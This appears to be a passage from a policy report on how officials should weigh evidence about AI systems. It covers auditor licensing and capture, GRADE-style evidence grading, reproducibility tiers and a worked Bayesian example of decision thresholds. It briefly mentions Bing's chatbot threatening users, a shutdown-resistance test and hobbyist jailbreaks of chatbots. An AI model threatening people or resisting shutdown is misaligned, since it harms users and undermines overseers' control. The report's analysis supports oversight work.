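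The burden on small evaluators depends on what the certificate is for. California's register looks affordable because the fee may not exceed the cost of running the scheme. A two-person firm could fill in the form in an afternoon, although keeping records for ten years and assembling the necessary specialists would be harder. Licensed accountants have an easier path, because the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's own rules and cover the required subjects. That will suit large accounting firms, which are good at checking controls but mostly lack long experience of trying to break language models.

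The larger risk to small evaluators is that, once a register exists, busy officials may informally start to ignore anyone who is not on it, whatever the website says about endorsement. They could then more easily dismiss Mindgard's findings about Doctronic, even though those findings would be just as true.

Capture is a danger mainly for auditors who qualify. Illinois bans payment by result, and California will do the same for verification organisations, but a company can still hire someone else the next year, which gives an auditor with one large client a reason to please it. An early draft of California's AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only until the audit is over, so an auditor could write a lenient report and join the company immediately afterwards. Engineers from AI companies will sit alongside safety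 experts on the working groups that advise on the state's criteria. The engineers' knowledge is necessary, but they will also be helping to decide who may judge their employers.

The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supports these laws, argues that AI auditors, like the large accounting firms, have a strong reason to be honest. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company. But Andersen was punished only after it had approved false accounts and investors had lost their money. Outsiders can at least check a company's published accounts for inconsistencies, whereas an AI auditor's client may redact most of the evidence, so a bad audit could go unnoticed for longer.

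Public, repeatable tests by people the company did not choose are the best protection against this. If an auditor approves a chatbot's safeguards and a hobbyist breaks them the same week with a method anyone can copy, officials will know to examine the auditor too. Certification is therefore much safer where outsiders remain free to test, and a state that introduces it should also give those outsiders a safe harbour.

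Virginia may be the next to decide who needs a licence to audit AI. The Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia's legislators have asked a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027. Hobbyists and security firms can carry on as before if the licence covers only audits that a law requires, as California's registration does. But if it covers anyone who "assesses" an AI system, a student who posts the results of 40 attempts to jailbreak a chatbot could be breaking the law.

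## How strong the evidence should be for each kind of decision

Even with a licensed auditor's report, officials must decide how much evidence a particular decision needs. Researchers disagree about this, but few think peer review should be the standard. Unreviewed research is already routine in US rulemaking. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Preprints accounted for 41.9% of the citations to research, so an agency that ignored them would lose much of the research it receives. Of these preprints, 43.5% had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

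### The argument over evidence-based policy

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are "transparent, replicable, and methodologically sound". He writes that review at a conference like NeurIPS gives only "some signal" that evidence meets this standard. He and others also want governments to help produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, and protecting outside researchers.

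In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), alongside similar statements from politicians and an investor, and reply that too high a standard favours inaction.

One argument is that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 28%, so they were much weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed.

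Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The history of tobacco regulation supports Casper and colleagues' argument less than it appears to. By 1965, when one of the witnesses they quote urged Congress not to act too soon, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was resisting strong evidence. Its success shows that an interested party can always ask for more evidence, which is a good reason to set the standard in advance, but it does not show that officials should act on weak evidence. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) largely agrees with Casper and colleagues but mentions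 another difference from tobacco: some AI executives talk openly about the dangers of their own products, although this may be a way to gain influence over regulators.

Some evidence supports suspicion of companies' motives. Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. They suggest that the industry's calls for evidence may be a delaying tactic. But a company describing its own product may also have less to cite. Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president of Meta. The group has since published such ties.

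The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, and the 2024 article called for strong evidence only before highly committal policy. Both sides could therefore accept a modest finding as support for a reporting requirement but not for a ban.

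They probably still differ on how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering a model "practically negligible", but some of their 15 proposals, including independent risk assessments, would impose a much larger one. By their count, none of seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the US, fully required such assessments in February 2025.

### How medicine rates evidence

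Bommasani cites public health as a field with a more mature way to judge evidence, a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, GRADE separates how certain the evidence is from how strongly to recommend a treatment.

Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 4* explains that evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from other studies of treatments starts as low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

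- risk of bias, because of flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- imprecision, usually because too few people took part;
- inconsistency between studies;
- indirectness, because the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those the decision concerns;
- publication bias, because unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished. A set of small, industry-funded studies should raise suspicion.

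Reviewers using GRADE can raise their rating of the evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining bias would have made the effect look smaller than it is. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* does not include peer review among the criteria.

Active Site's laboratory trial of novices shows how this might work for AI. Because it was randomised, it would start as high-certainty evidence. It would lose a level for imprecision, since only nine people finished the core tasks, and perhaps another for indirectness, since developers have replaced the models it tested. Losing both levels would make it low-certainty evidence about whether today's chatbots help novices, which seems about right. The MIT classroom exercise would start as low-certainty evidence and drop to very low.

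GRADE also allows strong recommendations based on weak evidence. The guideline *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* grades a strong recommendation 1C when the evidence is of low or very low quality. Panels can make such recommendations because they also weigh benefits against harms and consider factors such as cost and feasibility. An official could likewise report that the evidence of a fault is weak and still recommend that an agency pause a purchase.

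The system does not transfer perfectly, because its designers built it to estimate treatment effects from a body of studies, and an official often has only one report. It is also a poor fit for claims that something is possible, since a single genuine transcript can establish such a claim.

### Reproducibility standards

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check, which it calls an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a score on a routine benchmark usually release their code and test questions, but a company that says testers found its model gave no worrying help with biological weapons may publish only a few sentences.

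One proposal would have NeurIPS authors list each safety claim they make about an advanced model and state exactly what they tested and under what conditions. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
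| Controlled | The same material, but only with a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background context, but not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

The conference would begin with a checklist. In the second year, it would try out a confidential panel of five to seven people to examine at most five papers. In the third year, it would label accepted papers by tier and could reject papers whose authors had asked for secrecy in bad faith.

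One objection is that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of a conference, and that readers learn something about a claim if the company cannot show its evidence even to a confidential panel. This answer is reasonable, but it does not cover many of the evaluations officials rely on, such as METR's and CAISI's, which do not need a conference's approval.

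Officials could still adopt the tiers. For example, METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic would reach the controlled tier only after someone other than METR had checked it against the redacted evidence.

Reproducibility would not settle every dispute, as the argument over Palisade's shutdown test showed.

### The case for a stricter bar

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse, and that at least one independent team should have tried to break any major claim. Navaie found no independent verification in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, which suggests that the true share of papers with such verification is below about 28%. This figure is only indicative because the sample was small and one person coded it.

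Navaie's rule applies to claims that a system is safe. The same reasoning supports a lower standard of evidence for warnings, because officials cannot undo the mistake of wrongly dismissing a warning of severe harm. They should not demand hostile replication of every alarming report while taking a company's reassurances on trust.

Others want a strict standard for warnings too. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post updated in January 2026, argues that drastic action on AI requires results that have survived wide scrutiny and replication, though not necessarily peer review before publication. Its author adds that money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on a proven one. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision and may have no better evidence behind it. The commenter is right, but the author's point about cost still holds. The author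 also supports cheap general preparation for AI threats, so even this strict standard depends on how much the action costs.

US federal agencies have a formal standard in *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a May 2025 executive order. It lists nine requirements for science, including that it be reproducible and "subject to unbiased peer review", and restricts the use of "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios. Few AI evaluations could meet all nine. But when agencies make decisions, the order requires them to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, with peer review as one consideration alongside study design, fitness for purpose, replicability and reliable data. An agency can therefore use a preprint if it can justify the weight it gives it. Agency heads may also decide how far the order applies to national security work, which could include some AI testing.

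### A worked example

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors justify the evidence they require by considering the claim, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and the alternatives. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors fit together.

Before seeing any test, an official gives a claim that a chatbot has a dangerous fault a 10% chance of being true. A test flags 80% of true claims, but also 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false, so the test flags 80 true claims and 180 false ones. After one positive result, the probability that the claim is true is 80/260, or 31%. A second, independent test with the same accuracy flags 64 of those 80 true claims and 36 of the 180 false ones, so a second positive result raises the probability to 64%.

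The test's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often it gives a positive result when a claim is true as when it is false. Here the ratio is 80/20, or 4, so each independent positive result multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9.

If the first result has also passed peer review, and reviewers reject a third of the false positives but none of the true ones, the ratio rises from 4 to 6 and the probability to 80/200, or 40%. That assumption is fairly generous, because reviewers miss many errors, but review still helps much less than a second test.

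An official should act when the probability multiplied by the harm averted exceeds the cost of acting. If the harm averted is 100, and a query to the company costs 1, a purchasing pause 20 and a ban 50, the probability must exceed 1% for the query, 20% for the pause and 50% for the ban.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability that the claim is true | Decisions it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Query |
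| One positive result | 31% | Query, pause |
| One positive result that has passed review | 40% | Query, pause |
| Two independent positive results | 64% | Query, pause, ban |

The query was justified before any testing. Passing review does not change any of the three decisions, because 31% and 40% both lie between the thresholds for a pause and a ban. A single test would need a likelihood ratio above 9 to justify the ban.

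Rejection by reviewers would be more useful, because it would spare the official a needless pause in 60 of the 260 cases, a benefit of about 5 per claim (60/260 × 20). But if the harm builds up evenly over a year, waiting four months for the reviewers would add about 10 in expected harm (0.31 × 100 ÷ 3). So the official would do better to pause at once and lift the pause if reviewers reject the result.

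The answers depend on the starting probability, and sensible people will disagree about it. If it is 2%, one positive result raises it to 8% and two raise it to 25%. If it is 30%, one result raises it to 63%, which is enough for a ban. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests checking whether the same action is justified under every credible possibility. Here the query meets that test, but the ban doesn't because one positive result justifies it only at the higher starting probability.

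The rule also assumes that each action would prevent all the harm. If a pause prevented only half, its threshold would double to 40%, and one unreviewed result would no longer be enough. A query prevents no harm by itself, so it is worth making only if the official is prepared to act on the answer.

### Shared errors and unpublished results

The 64% figure assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If both teams used the same prompts and the same grading model, a false claim flagged by the first test might have a 60% chance of being flagged by the second, instead of 20%. The second test would then flag 108 of the 180 false claims, and the probability after two positive results would be 64/172, or 37%, which is too low for the ban. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at 31%.

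Valisure and the Stanford researchers made the same kind of mistake when they tested ranitidine, so their agreement was weak evidence. An official who can run one more test should therefore usually choose a different method, as the FDA did, rather than repeat the first test exactly, unless there is some doubt that the first result happened as reported.

Selective publication weakens even the first result. Suppose a team runs the test up to five times, with small changes, and publishes the first positive result. It will almost always get one if the claim is true, but it will also get one 67% of the time if the claim is false (1 − 0.8⁵). The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, and the published result raises the claim's probability from 10% to only 14%. Results from two such teams would raise it to just under 20%, which is still too low to justify the pause.

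Unpublished tests do similar damage. With these numbers, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, so it cancels a positive one. If two teams publish positive results and two others don't publish their negative results, the true probability is still 10%, but someone who sees only the positive results would calculate 64%. Officials can partly protect themselves by asking how many tests a team ran and whether it registered its plan in advance.

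### Whether false alarms erode trust

An official who follows these thresholds will often be wrong. Of the 260 claims that test positive once, 180 are false, so 69% of the pauses will be needless. The pauses are still worthwhile by this calculation, since they cause losses of 5,200 in total (260 × 20) and avert harm of 8,000 (80 × 100). But if each needless pause also caused a loss of credibility equivalent to about 16, the gain would disappear.

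The evidence on how warnings lose credibility comes from other fields and is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which drivers paid less attention to a system that gave many false alarms, and others in which the number of false alarms made little difference. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, repeated false alarms about volcanoes can make people less willing to respond, but missed eruptions also damage trust. People later considered the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, justified even though no eruption followed, while officials who failed to warn of eruptions elsewhere faced lasting criticism. Stating the uncertainty openly seems to help preserve credibility.

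Fear of raising a false alarm can also keep people quiet. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers and local policymakers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. Letting people warn anonymously would reduce this fear. Evaluators who depend on donations may instead feel pressure to warn, so officials probably hear too many warnings from some sources and too few from others.

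An evaluator and an official can also reasonably choose different thresholds. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a forum discussion, describes a shepherd who considers a wolf 100 times as bad as giving a warning, and neighbours who consider it only 10 times as bad as responding. By the rule above, the shepherd should call out if the chance of a wolf is at least 1%, but the neighbours should come only if it is at least 10%. A non-profit that exists to prevent catastrophes may likewise be right to publish a finding even if a regulator should not act on it. The non-profit can help the regulator by saying how likely it thinks the danger is.

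### Evidence for each decision

Officials seldom have numbers this precise, but they can usually tell which decisions impose little burden and which are hard to reverse. The table suggests what evidence would normally be enough for each kind of decision when the possible harm is serious.

| Decision | Evidence that would normally be enough |
|---|---|
| Asking a company questions | One report with enough detail to check |
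| Opening an investigation | A report that someone has reproduced, or that the company cannot answer |
| Pausing a purchase | One sound test of the product on offer, or of a very similar version |
| Warning the public | A result that officials have confirmed with a suitable method, and some idea of how common the problem is |
| Requiring records, tests or incident reports | Similar findings about several companies' systems |
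| Suing | Enough to expect to meet the legal standard, which in most US civil cases is that the claim is more likely true than not |
| Banning a product, or limiting what developers may build | Independent results from different methods that measure the harm itself, and no cheaper remedy |

This approach works less well when the possible harm is very large. If the harm in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold for a ban would fall to 0.5%, and the official should ban the chatbot before anyone had tested it. People who fear a catastrophe from AI may accept that conclusion, but by the reasoning in the forum post on evidence, it would prove that the method can justify anything. The harm figure is itself a guess, and the more extreme it is, the less an official should rely on it. But however large the harm, a pause costing 20 is better than the ban if it would prevent the same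 harm while someone runs the test. High stakes are therefore a strong reason for officials to take early, reversible action and to pay for a second test quickly.
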